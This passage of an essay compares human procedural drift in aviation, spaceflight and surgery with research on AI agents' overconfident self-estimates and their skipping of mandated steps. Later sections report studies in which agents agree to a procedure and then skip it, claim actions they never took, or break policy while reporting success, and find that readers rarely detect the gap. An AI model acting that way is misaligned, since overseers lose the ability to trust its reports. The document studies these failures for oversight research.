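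Unlike the Bedford pilots, CrowdStrike's engineers seem to have followed their procedure. The company had put content updates in a tier with lighter checks because they were settings rather than code, even though a bad setting could do as much damage as bad code. Aircraft software engineers, who classify software by the worst effect its failure could have, would have put both kinds of update in the same tier.

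Speed mattered because customers are exposed to new attacks while they wait for an update, but a quick trial would have delayed this one very little. Delta Air Lines, which is suing over 7,000 cancelled flights, alleges that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the fault. A Georgia judge has allowed the airline to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The court has not decided whether Delta is right, but the technical account makes the airline's claim about the test very plausible, because the crash came as soon as the program used the new setting.

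Such a test is worth its cost. At 10 to 12 updates a day, CrowdStrike releases about 4,000 a year. Even if only one update in 40,000, or about one a decade, caused a $5.4 billion failure, the average loss would be $135,000 per update, far more than it costs to try each one on a few machines first. CrowdStrike now tests every content update and releases it in stages, and customers can choose to receive it later.

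### Surgical checklists and ticked boxes

Surgery offers better evidence than single accidents, because researchers have compared thousands of patients before and after hospitals introduced a checklist. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the surgical site before the operation, and a nurse confirms the sponge and instrument counts at the end.

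The study compared 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the list with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements could explain part of the fall, and the teams knew researchers were watching them. It is also hard to credit the whole effect to the list, since many of its items take a few seconds and concern rare mistakes.

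In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study from Ontario, where the government had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

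The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is quite possible, but a halving of the odds is not. Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. Urbach's team 
counted complications using administrative records, which miss many of them.

Another explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial published alongside the study. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in nearly all operations, but Urbach's team could not observe what happened in the operating rooms.

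Researchers who did observe operations elsewhere found that teams skipped many items. In 2012, Shauna Levy and colleagues reported on 142 operations at a children's hospital. Records showed 100% completion of the pre-incision part of the checklist, but teams carried out an average of four of its 13 items, and no team carried out all of them. Stephanie Russ and colleagues (2015) watched teams at five English hospitals and found that they covered about two thirds of the items at this stage. In more than 70% of cases, not everyone stopped to listen.

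The effect of completing the checklist on patients is harder to establish. Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied about 25,000 patients at a hospital in Utrecht, where teams completed the whole checklist in 39% of operations. Patients with a complete checklist had 56% lower odds of dying than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Patients with a partly completed checklist did no better than the earlier group. Some of the difference probably comes from the patients rather than the checklist, because a team is more likely to finish it when the patient is stable and nobody is in a hurry.

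The best evidence that a checklist can work comes from a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order and trained the staff in each. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was too small to rule out chance.

These studies suggest that the checklist helps when teams really use it, and that ordering people to use it mostly ensures that the boxes get ticked. A false tick can be worse than an empty box, because a surgeon who sees that nobody has confirmed the patient's allergies can ask about them, but probably won't ask after seeing a tick.

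The Ontario results also show why it is risky to conclude from compliance records that a step had no effect. A hospital that recorded 98% completion and saw no improvement might drop the checks as useless, even though its staff had seldom done them. Before a principal removes a step because it produced no benefit, it should find out whether anyone was doing it.

### Why skipping spreads

A check that finds nothing gives the same result as skipping it, but takes longer. According to the NTSB, pilots who repeat a check for years without seeing it catch anything begin to think it unimportant and put the effort into something else. Eventually skipping it becomes normal for that crew, and the written procedure no longer describes how they fly. The NTSB calls this procedural drift, a term it takes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

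The Bedford pilots made about 235 takeoffs a year. If they forgot the gust lock once in 1,000 flights, they could expect to fly for more than four years before the check would have caught a mistake. Until then, each skipped check would save them a few seconds and seem to do no harm.

Skipping the check also deprives a crew of mild warnings. A crew that does the check and finds the lock still on loses half a minute and learns that they sometimes forget to release it. Without the check, their first sign of trouble may be an accident.

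Flying with unfamiliar colleagues can slow the drift away from procedure. A contract pilot who had flown with one of the Bedford pilots several years earlier remembered him doing the full check before every flight, though from memory. The Bedford pilot later flew almost entirely with the same colleague, and the two could drop the check without surprising anyone. Airlines routinely pair pilots who don't know each other, and the NTSB thinks this helps keep them close to the written procedure, because it is the only one they both know.

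In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in a much larger organisation, in the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected hot gas would never damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and decided that the seals had enough margin, so flights continued. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable.

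Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, including its long formal reviews before each launch, but had come to regard more damage as normal. Her phrase therefore does not mean rule-breaking, though people often use it that way. An organisation can carry out every mandated review and still accept more and more risk if its reviewers take past survival as proof of safety.

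An AI agent that starts each session without memories can't pick up a habit this way on the job. It could still pick one up in training, if training rewards correct results and skipping a check seldom changes the result. It would then get the same lopsided feedback as the pilots, over far more tasks.

### When following the procedure is the mistake

In a 2003 article, *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker questions whether stricter compliance is the remedy. He argues that a procedure can't specify everything about the situations it will be used in, so applying it well takes skill, including skill at judging when it doesn't fit. When it doesn't fit, either following it or adapting it can lead to an accident. Investigators will then blame people for being inflexible if they followed it, or for breaking the rules if they adapted it.

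The Bedford pilots tried and failed to free a stuck gust lock by cutting hydraulic pressure, an adaptation that some Gulfstream pilots used without the manufacturer's approval. It works when the aircraft is parked or taxiing slowly. At 150 knots, air was pressing on the tail so hard that releasing the lock would have taken about 189 pounds of force on the handle, more than most people could manage. The pilots probably didn't know this, and the attempt used up time they needed for stopping.

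Dekker's example of a failure to adapt is Swissair Flight 111, which left New York for Geneva on September 2, 1998. The pilots noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit, and four minutes later they reported smoke and turned towards Halifax. They worked through the airline's checklist for smoke of unknown origin and turned away from the airport to dump fuel, because the aircraft was too heavy for a normal landing. In Dekker's account, the co-pilot suggested descending faster, but the captain kept to the checklist. The fire spread above the cockpit ceiling, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about 20 minutes after the first smell, killing all 229 people on board.

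Canada's Transportation Safety Board investigated for more than four years and calculated that, from any point after the aircraft began its descent, the pilots could not have kept control for long enough to reach the airport and land. Skipping the checklist and the fuel dump at that stage would therefore not have saved the aircraft.

Swissair's smoke checklist was still a bad procedure. It could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and landing came at the end. In 15 earlier in-flight fires that the investigators reviewed, the time from the first sign of fire to the crash or landing ranged from 5 to 35 minutes. A crew that followed the checklist to the end could easily run out of time in a fire that left a chance of landing. The Swissair pilots couldn't have known that their fire left no such chance, so that finding doesn't settle whether they should have hurried. But it does make the crash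 poor evidence that adapting saves lives.

In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), Andrew Hale and David Borys review the wider research and describe two models of safety rules. In the first, experts write the rules in advance, workers follow them, and any violation is an error or misconduct. In the second, rules grow out of experience, and skilled workers adapt them to circumstances the rule-writers didn't foresee. The title refers to a form of industrial action in which employees slow an organisation down by following every rule exactly, which works only because the rules don't describe how the job normally gets done.

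The first model gives managers little reason to find out why people break a rule, and they may respond to each accident by adding more rules until nobody can follow them all. The second relies on workers being as expert as they think they are, and leaves newcomers and inspectors unsure what the rule is. Hale and Borys want organisations to combine the two by watching how people work, providing a way to handle exceptions, and rewriting or scrapping rules that don't fit. Workers would play a large part because they know where the rules fail. An AI agent could contribute in the same way, as long as someone reads its objections.

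Dekker's argument gives much less support to skipping a check because a job feels ordinary. The Swissair pilots had smoke in the cockpit, a clear sign that they might need to depart from routine. The Bedford pilots had no such sign before any of the takeoffs on which they skipped the check. They got one when the throttles stopped partway, but they continued the takeoff.

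## How well can an AI agent tell that a task is easy?

An agent that is allowed to skip checks on easy tasks has to know which tasks are easy. Researchers test this by asking agents how likely they are to succeed and comparing the answers with the results. Most agents are overconfident. A principal with good records can correct for overconfidence, but no correction helps if the agent is equally confident about the tasks it gets right and the tasks it gets wrong.

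### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two agents each do 100 small tasks and get 90 right. Agent A estimates beforehand that each task has a 90% chance of success. Agent B estimates 99% for 80 of the tasks, one of which fails, and 95% for the other 20, nine of which fail.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimate | 90% | 98% |
| Actual success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Failures found by checking the 20 lowest-rated tasks | 2 on average (all tie, so the 20 are random) | 9 |
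| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities of success and actual success rates. Agent A is perfectly calibrated, while Agent B is poorly calibrated because the tasks it rates at 95% succeed only 55% of the time. But Agent B is far more useful to a principal who can check 20 tasks, because nine of the ten failures are among the tasks to which it gives lower estimates.

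The last row gives the AUROC, a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. After a few hundred tasks, the principal could learn to read Agent B's "95%" as 55%. Agent A gives every task the same number, so the principal can't use its estimates to tell which tasks need a check, even after adjusting them.

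Even a decent AUROC can be useless for deciding which checks to skip. Suppose an agent gives 50 hard-looking tasks a 30% chance of success and 50 easy-looking tasks a 95% chance, and 25 of the hard-looking tasks and five of the easy-looking ones fail. The AUROC is 0.74. The hard-looking tasks would be checked anyway, so the agent needs to tell which of the easy-looking tasks will fail. It can't, because it gave them all the same rating.

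The two agents in the earlier example of 1,000 tasks would have AUROCs of about 0.78 and 0.59. With a penalty of 400 units per fault, skipping checks produced a gain for the first agent and a loss for the second.

### A hundred hard programming tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made its estimate before the work began, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, or after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change). In another version, it had to look for bugs in the patch before making its estimate.

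| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

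All three models were badly overconfident, and none was good at telling successes from failures. The AUROCs are imprecise because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. For Claude's estimates before the work, the plausible AUROC range is 0.49 to 0.78. The overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance. Across all models and methods, the estimating agents gave at least a 70% chance of success to 62% of the attempts that failed, but under 30% to only 11% of those that succeeded.

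Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the agent's estimates, and may have made them worse. On one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, because the solution required an exact internal name from the Chromium browser that would be hard to find. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but its earlier doubt was correct and the patch failed.

During the work, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so a principal who ordered extra checks whenever confidence dropped would be ordering them almost at random.

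Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Asking an agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic, but GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction, which needs no second review, calibrated GPT's ordinary estimates better. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but there were so few successes that this could be chance. A bug-seeking review also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

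One case closely resembles the timeout change. An agent working on Open Library, an online book catalogue, had to make an identifier appear in search results. Its one-line patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. An ordinary reviewer agent saw a small change that followed the pattern of the lines around it and gave it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-seeking reviewer gave it 25%, because it had read the function that assembles the output and found that the function would drop the new field. The patch failed. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but here the problem could not be seen in the one-line change itself.

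These tasks were hard, so the study doesn't directly measure errors on trivial-looking ones. Gemini overestimated its success by 55 percentage points, but on tasks it gets right 96% of the time, it could overestimate by at most 4. A direct test would need many small tasks, a few with hidden complications. If the agent failed 4% of them, 1,000 tasks would yield only 40 failures to study, which may be why researchers prefer hard benchmarks.

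### Acting on the estimate

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, started with easier work, asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before making the prediction. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in Anthropic's Claude family.

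Each model then received a series of nine contracts, which it could accept or decline. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. It could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would break even. The models made roughly rational choices given how likely they thought they were to succeed, but they did poorly because those estimates were too high. An overconfident agent will therefore probably skip too many checks, even if its instructions explain perfectly how to weigh the effort of checking against the risk of error.

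Some models learned from failure within the series. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. They hardly got better at telling which tasks they could do. GPT-4.1 changed little and roughly broke even throughout. An agent that became more cautious about checks in the same way would do more of them on every kind of task, which is safe but adds back most of the work that discretion was supposed to avoid.

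In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

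Claude's confidence rose here but fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study. One possible explanation is that the working agent judged its own progress here, while in their study a separate agent judged unfinished work that wasn't its own. In both cases, more work on a task often didn't make the estimate more informative. So an agent that reads further before deciding whether to skip a step may become more confident without getting better at spotting trouble.

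### Newer models

Some of the models in these studies are now more than a year old. Later results vary more, though overconfidence is still common.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, comes closest to testing tasks that look easy to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. On one set of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5, but only 83% were right. Because nearly all its estimates were close to the maximum, they could do little to show which answers were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its estimates more widely and was close to calibrated on the plainer version of the test. A principal therefore can't assume that different models' confidence estimates are equally reliable.

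The gap was far larger in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

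These problems were hard, but the model had picked them because they looked within its reach, much as an agent picks tasks that look safe to hurry. Within that group, the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a self-estimate can help rank tasks even when the number itself is far off. Khaitan and colleagues also noticed that the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as nearly a full proof.

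On command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) found overestimates ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The gap was two or three points wider on a harder benchmark. By contrast, in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), agents' beliefs about whether they could complete a Terminal-Bench task had an AUROC of about 0.89, based on about 70 reports. This result is impressive, but part of it could come from a mix of obviously easy and obviously hard tasks, and telling those apart doesn't help an agent decide which easy-looking tasks to check.

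Agents can also overestimate how much work a task takes while underestimating the risk of failure. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks. The forecasts were too long for 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, 66% of GPT-6 Astra's and 63% of Fable 5.1's. Sol's were typically about three times too long. Yet in a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored their own finished programs about 20 points too high on average, and their scores were only weakly related to how well each program worked.

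### Misleading signs of difficulty

The length of a request is a very weak clue to its difficulty. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected the results of 497 agent set-ups on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They worked out how hard each task was from which agents had solved it, then tried to predict the order of difficulty within each benchmark from the task descriptions alone. The length of the description had a rank correlation with difficulty of only about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

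Their best method combined many clues, including how well other models could predict the wording of a written analysis of the task. It reached 0.40 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, but only 0.23 on a benchmark it had never seen. This difference is a good reason to use local records. An online shop that trained a predictor on its own past changes would probably do better than one that relied on an agent's general sense of what is easy, although even 0.40 leaves many tasks in the wrong order. Krsteski and Meyer calculate that prediction takes about a twenty-fifth of the text processing needed to measure a task's difficulty by running ten attempts.

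They also show that a predictor can score well without distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. In their data, a method that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715. It could separate successes from failures because some agents are stronger than others, but that difference doesn't help anyone decide which task to check.

How hard people find a task can also be a misleading guide to how hard it is for an agent. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models added small numbers with perfect accuracy but did badly at counting the zeros in a large grid, which people find tedious but undemanding. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), written from experience of reviewing such tasks, adds that an interactive text menu, which people find straightforward, can completely stall an agent. So when an engineer tells an agent that a task is simple, it may be simple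 for engineers but still hard for the agent.

A single number can also affect how much work an agent does. In one experiment, researchers asked Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model that doesn't write out its reasoning, to add an automatic type check to a Python package, fix any errors the check reported, and commit its changes. A type check looks for places where a program might use the wrong kind of data. The researchers planted different numbers of errors and ran each version 100 times.

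| Errors reported | Runs that quit without a commit | Of these, runs with no repairs | Median steps before quitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The more errors the model saw, the sooner it gave up and the less it tried. It could have used the full list to estimate how long the repairs would take, at roughly one line per error, but nothing in its output shows that it did. It seems to have reacted only to the number of errors. That number was a fair guide to the amount of work in this case, but the model never checked whether it was.

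The decision also depended on how credit was awarded, which is unrelated to difficulty. When there were 258 errors and a note said only a complete fix would earn credit, the model began genuine repairs in one run out of 100. When the note promised partial credit, it began them in 41. In this experiment, the model avoided genuine repairs on a task that looked large. "One number in one file" might be the same kind of signal in the opposite direction, although the experiment didn't test that.

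### Signals inside the model

An agent's stated confidence may leave out information that the model has. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to make predictions from a neural network's internal activity. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted, before a model had written anything, whether its first attempt at a program would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction from prompt length.

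This is far better than most stated estimates above, but the probe may mostly be recognising hard problems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) makes this criticism of most work that predicts success from internal signals, because few studies control for problem difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes recovered how hard people find a problem much better than they recovered the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The correlation for the model's success rate fell as GPT-OSS did more reasoning.

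*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a related weakness in two small Qwen2.5 agents doing simulated household chores. Before any calibration training, the agents' confidence distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.74 over all steps. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts by the same agent at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.65 for both agents. A prediction based only on the number of steps taken so far did better, at 0.75 and 0.68. An agent like this might correctly judge that a chore is usually easy but fail to detect that its current attempt is going wrong, which is when a final check is most useful.

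Probes also can't reveal what the model hasn't seen. Before the agent opens checkout's code, the network's activity can't represent this shop's 45-second rule. At best, a probe could detect a general expectation that other parts of a system often depend on payment settings.

### Estimate, execute, expand

There is still a case for letting an agent act on a rough estimate if something catches its mistakes. Yin and Feng tested an agent that does the minimum that fits its first guess and searches more widely only if a check fails. They call this method E3, for "estimate, execute, expand".

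To compare methods, Yin and Feng measure wasted effort:

(actual cost − minimum cost) ÷ minimum cost

A score of 0 means no waste, and 4 means the agent used five times the resources the task needed. Resource use combines time, text processed, tool calls and files read in full. The minimum for each task could be calculated exactly because the simulated tasks were built for the study. The measure covers only successful runs, since an agent that uses few resources but fails hasn't been efficient.

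In the simulator, E3 and a method that read everything first both completed all 121 tasks. E3's average waste was 0.55, compared with 12.9 for reading everything, and its total cost was 85% lower. But reading everything is a very wasteful baseline. A smarter method that searched first, read the files it found and followed their links to others also completed every task, with a waste of 1.21. E3's cost was only 16% lower than that method's. On changes that affected the whole project, E3's cost was higher because it sometimes had to go back for indirect dependencies that the other method looked for from the start.

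The estimate contributed less than the name suggests. It saved some money, but the check and the wider search made the method reliable. When Yin and Feng removed the estimate, so that the agent always began with the smallest possible search, success stayed at 100% and cost rose by 20%. Without the wider search, as described earlier, the agent failed all 18 tasks with a disguised dependency.

If the simulator's final check had missed half of the 18 hidden dependencies, nine wrong edits would have gone through and success would have fallen to about 93%. The agent would also have reported those nine as finished, since it stops as soon as the check passes.

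Real agents often have much weaker checks. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages and usually stopped when their own tests passed. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Among runs at the same stage of the same task, the hidden pass rate was 53% after a passing self-test and 48% after a failing one, so the agent's own result barely predicted the hidden result. An existing test suite is a better check. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B often ran the file or module that would later hold the hidden tests. When that run passed, 28% of its patches still failed the hidden tests.

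E3 has a further weakness outside the simulator, because the agent's estimate also affects how it checks its work. The agent tests an edit locally if it judges the risk to be low, and runs the heavier test only on changes it considers risky. An agent that underestimates the timeout change would therefore read too little and also choose the payment service's own tests, which pass. The principal can avoid this by setting the final check in advance, regardless of the agent's estimate. E3 also assumes that an agent whose first attempt fails loses only the time it takes to try again. This is true of an edit in a test copy, but a wider search can't restore records that the agent has already deleted.

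Yin and Feng's test on a live model was much smaller. They gave GPT-4o five edits to make to a real Python library and ran each edit three times under each of three sets of instructions. The agent told to use E3 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, and the provider's usage limit caused the one failure. The agent with plain instructions succeeded in all 15, and the one told to read everything first succeeded in 12.

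E3 used 18% less text than the thorough agent but only 4% less than the plain one, and it showed no clear saving on the two simplest edits. GPT-4o opened an average of only one to four files per task, even when told to read everything. The 85% saving was therefore specific to the simulator. For an agent that already reads this little, permission to read less would save almost nothing, and the agent could still miss a dependency in a file it never opened.

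## Do AI agents leave out steps they were told to take?

An agent that can choose which checks to run will skip checks it needs if it underestimates a task's difficulty. Making the checks mandatory doesn't reliably prevent this, because agents often leave out mandatory steps too. A task that looks easy is only one of several possible reasons.

### Fifty files in one call

Shin gave six models 50 files to check. Each model could open the files one at a time or send them all to a batch tool, and Shin used the log of tool calls to measure the share it opened individually. Shin tested four wordings of the request, with ten sessions per model for each. With the default wording, no model opened any file individually. The table gives each model's average share for the other three wordings.

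| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

In the default sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times and then batched the files every time. Across all six models, the agreement rate was at least 90%.

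Shin summarises the default request as "check these files", which doesn't forbid batching, so the zeros for that request are weaker evidence of disobedience than they seem. When the request did forbid batching, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o still opened none individually, but it opened 62% that way when the request mentioned a senior auditor, which is hard to explain. The study is therefore good evidence that models will agree to a procedure and not follow it, but much weaker evidence that most models ignore a plain prohibition.

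Shin then removed the batching tools from three of the models, and the average share of files they opened individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini went from opening no files individually to opening all of them, so they could have followed the procedure all along. Llama opened only 24% and presumably left the rest unread. In another test, the models kept their tools but received one corrective message partway through, which was enough to get them to follow the procedure in all 30 default sessions.

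Agents also skipped steps when they had no batching tool. In one task, they were told to find and mask personal information in a document before analysing it, and they did so in 4% of sessions. They followed the instruction in another task, to record a reason for each decision, in 97%. Shin's explanation is that people who rate a model's answers during training reward detailed reasons but can't see whether the model masked anything first. This is plausible, but the two tasks differ in other ways, and Shin didn't vary the rewards.

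In a small pilot, Shin tried to correct the problem by further training two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on examples of agents that had followed the procedure. Afterwards, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time but never completed the whole procedure. Shin attributes this to their original training. Models this small may also be unable to work through a long list of files.

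### Can a reader tell?

To find out whether people would notice, Shin asked nine volunteers to read what the agent had written in 29 sessions, without the logs, and decide whether it had complied, partly complied or falsely claimed to comply. The volunteers barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Random guessing among the three labels would have got about five right, so the volunteers seem to have been too suspicious rather than just uncertain.

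Language models did little better as judges. They typically classified 40–53% of the sessions correctly, and the best score was 60%. A judge who always answered "complied" would have scored 52%.

Shin also offers a mathematical argument that nobody can reliably detect the gap from text alone. Shin divides an agent's behaviour into a part that the text predicts and a remainder, defines the gap as the remainder, and assumes that the remainder is statistically independent of the text. The conclusion follows almost at once from these assumptions, but they could easily fail. For example, Shin planted errors in the files, and an agent that batched the files might miss more of those errors. A reader who knew where the errors were could then see a difference in the report.

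A second argument is that the gap is inevitable if training rewards only what a model writes. Such training gives a model no reason to prefer the full procedure to a shortcut that leads to the same text. But the proof assumes that the model will take the shortcut, and the proof doesn't apply to training that scores an agent's actions.

Shin worked alone, tested models that are now old, and used a tedious instruction with no obvious purpose. Newer studies with more varied rules still find plenty of non-compliance.

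### Successes that broke the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for "corrupt successes", in which an agent gets the right result but breaks a rule. They used τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each task four times. GPT-5 then checked every transcript against the company's policy for six kinds of failure, including breaking the policy, misstating it, and claiming to have done something the agent hadn't.

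Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt. GPT-5 had succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop's tasks, but when Cao and colleagues stopped counting corrupt successes, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of tasks.

These figures don't measure how often agents skipped a step. An agent counts as corrupt if it never checks whether a customer qualifies for a refund, but also if it makes the check and then misquotes the refund policy. The researchers read 131 of the cases themselves and found that most of Mistral's failures were false statements about data or policy. They also found faults in τ-bench itself, including tasks that didn't account for legitimate ways of helping the customer. GPT-5 judged its own transcripts as well as the others.

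In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) measured missing steps more directly. They turned six procedure manuals into 285 tasks, each with checks that a program can run on the agent's trace. A check might require a certain tool call, forbid one, or require one call before another. A language model wrote the checks, and a logic solver looked for contradictions between them and a separately written formal version of the manual.

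Six models, most of them small, attempted each task five times and failed 10,895 checks. In 58% of these failures, a required call was missing. In another 18%, a rule about order failed because one of the calls it referred to was missing. Only 2% came from agents that made the right calls in the wrong order. Not all of the 76% with missing calls were skipped steps, because the check also counts a call as missing if the agent used the wrong details, such as looking up a different product.

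The missing calls were mostly lookups. In one task, a customer asks to swap an item in an order and pay the difference. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6, the largest open model in the test, looked up the customer, the order and both items, found that nobody could change the order any more, and left it alone. Two smaller models looked up only the order and then tried to change it, also in all five attempts. They skipped the lookups that would have shown they should stop, like an agent that raises the payment timeout without reading checkout's code.

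### Is omission the usual failure?

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules. They classified failures by the kind of rule broken. Rules that require an action or set a minimum can be broken only by doing too little, while rules that forbid an action or set a maximum can be broken only by doing too much. Of 8,440 failures, 77.1% came from doing too little.

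Agents did too little in 23.8% of the 27,306 cases where they could, and too much in 20.8% of the 8,443 cases where they could. Because these rates are close, Huang and colleagues attribute the larger number of omissions mainly to the larger number of chances to omit something. The 76% in *MANTRA* needs the same caution, because when most checks require calls, most failures will be missing calls.

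A failure rate of a fifth to a quarter is still high, and it probably makes instructions look more effective than they are, because an agent gets credit for rules it would have followed anyway. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues ran nine models without the rules to see what they did by default, and used their own judgement where that evidence was missing. All 12 models in the main test scored lower on rules that went against default habits than on the full set of rules, by an average of 5.8 percentage points.

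These habits offer another explanation for Shin's result. Models often explain their decisions without being asked, but they may rarely mask personal information unless told to.

The individual scores are noisy. A language model helped decide nearly 87% of the verdicts, and when the researchers had a different model judge a sample, the two models agreed only 62% of the time. But the drop on rules that went against habit also appeared in the verdicts made without a language model, where it averaged 13 points.

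### Harder cases, more broken rules

In *BABA-Bench*, where agents act for patients, the share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in light cases to 24% in standard cases and 45% in hard ones. This suggests that agents didn't break rules mainly because tasks looked trivial, since breaches would then have been most common in easy cases.

The increase may occur because hard cases contain more rules to break. By the benchmark's counts, an agent has to obtain an average of 0.6 extra permissions in a light case, 2.6 in a standard case and 3.8 in a hard one. If an agent had a 15% chance of missing each permission, however hard the case was, it would miss at least one in about 8% of light cases, 33% of standard cases and 44% of hard ones. These estimates fit the observed breach rates well for light and hard cases and less well for standard ones. The calculation is rough, since some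 breaches had nothing to do with permissions, but it suggests that agents may not be any more careless about each permission in a hard case.

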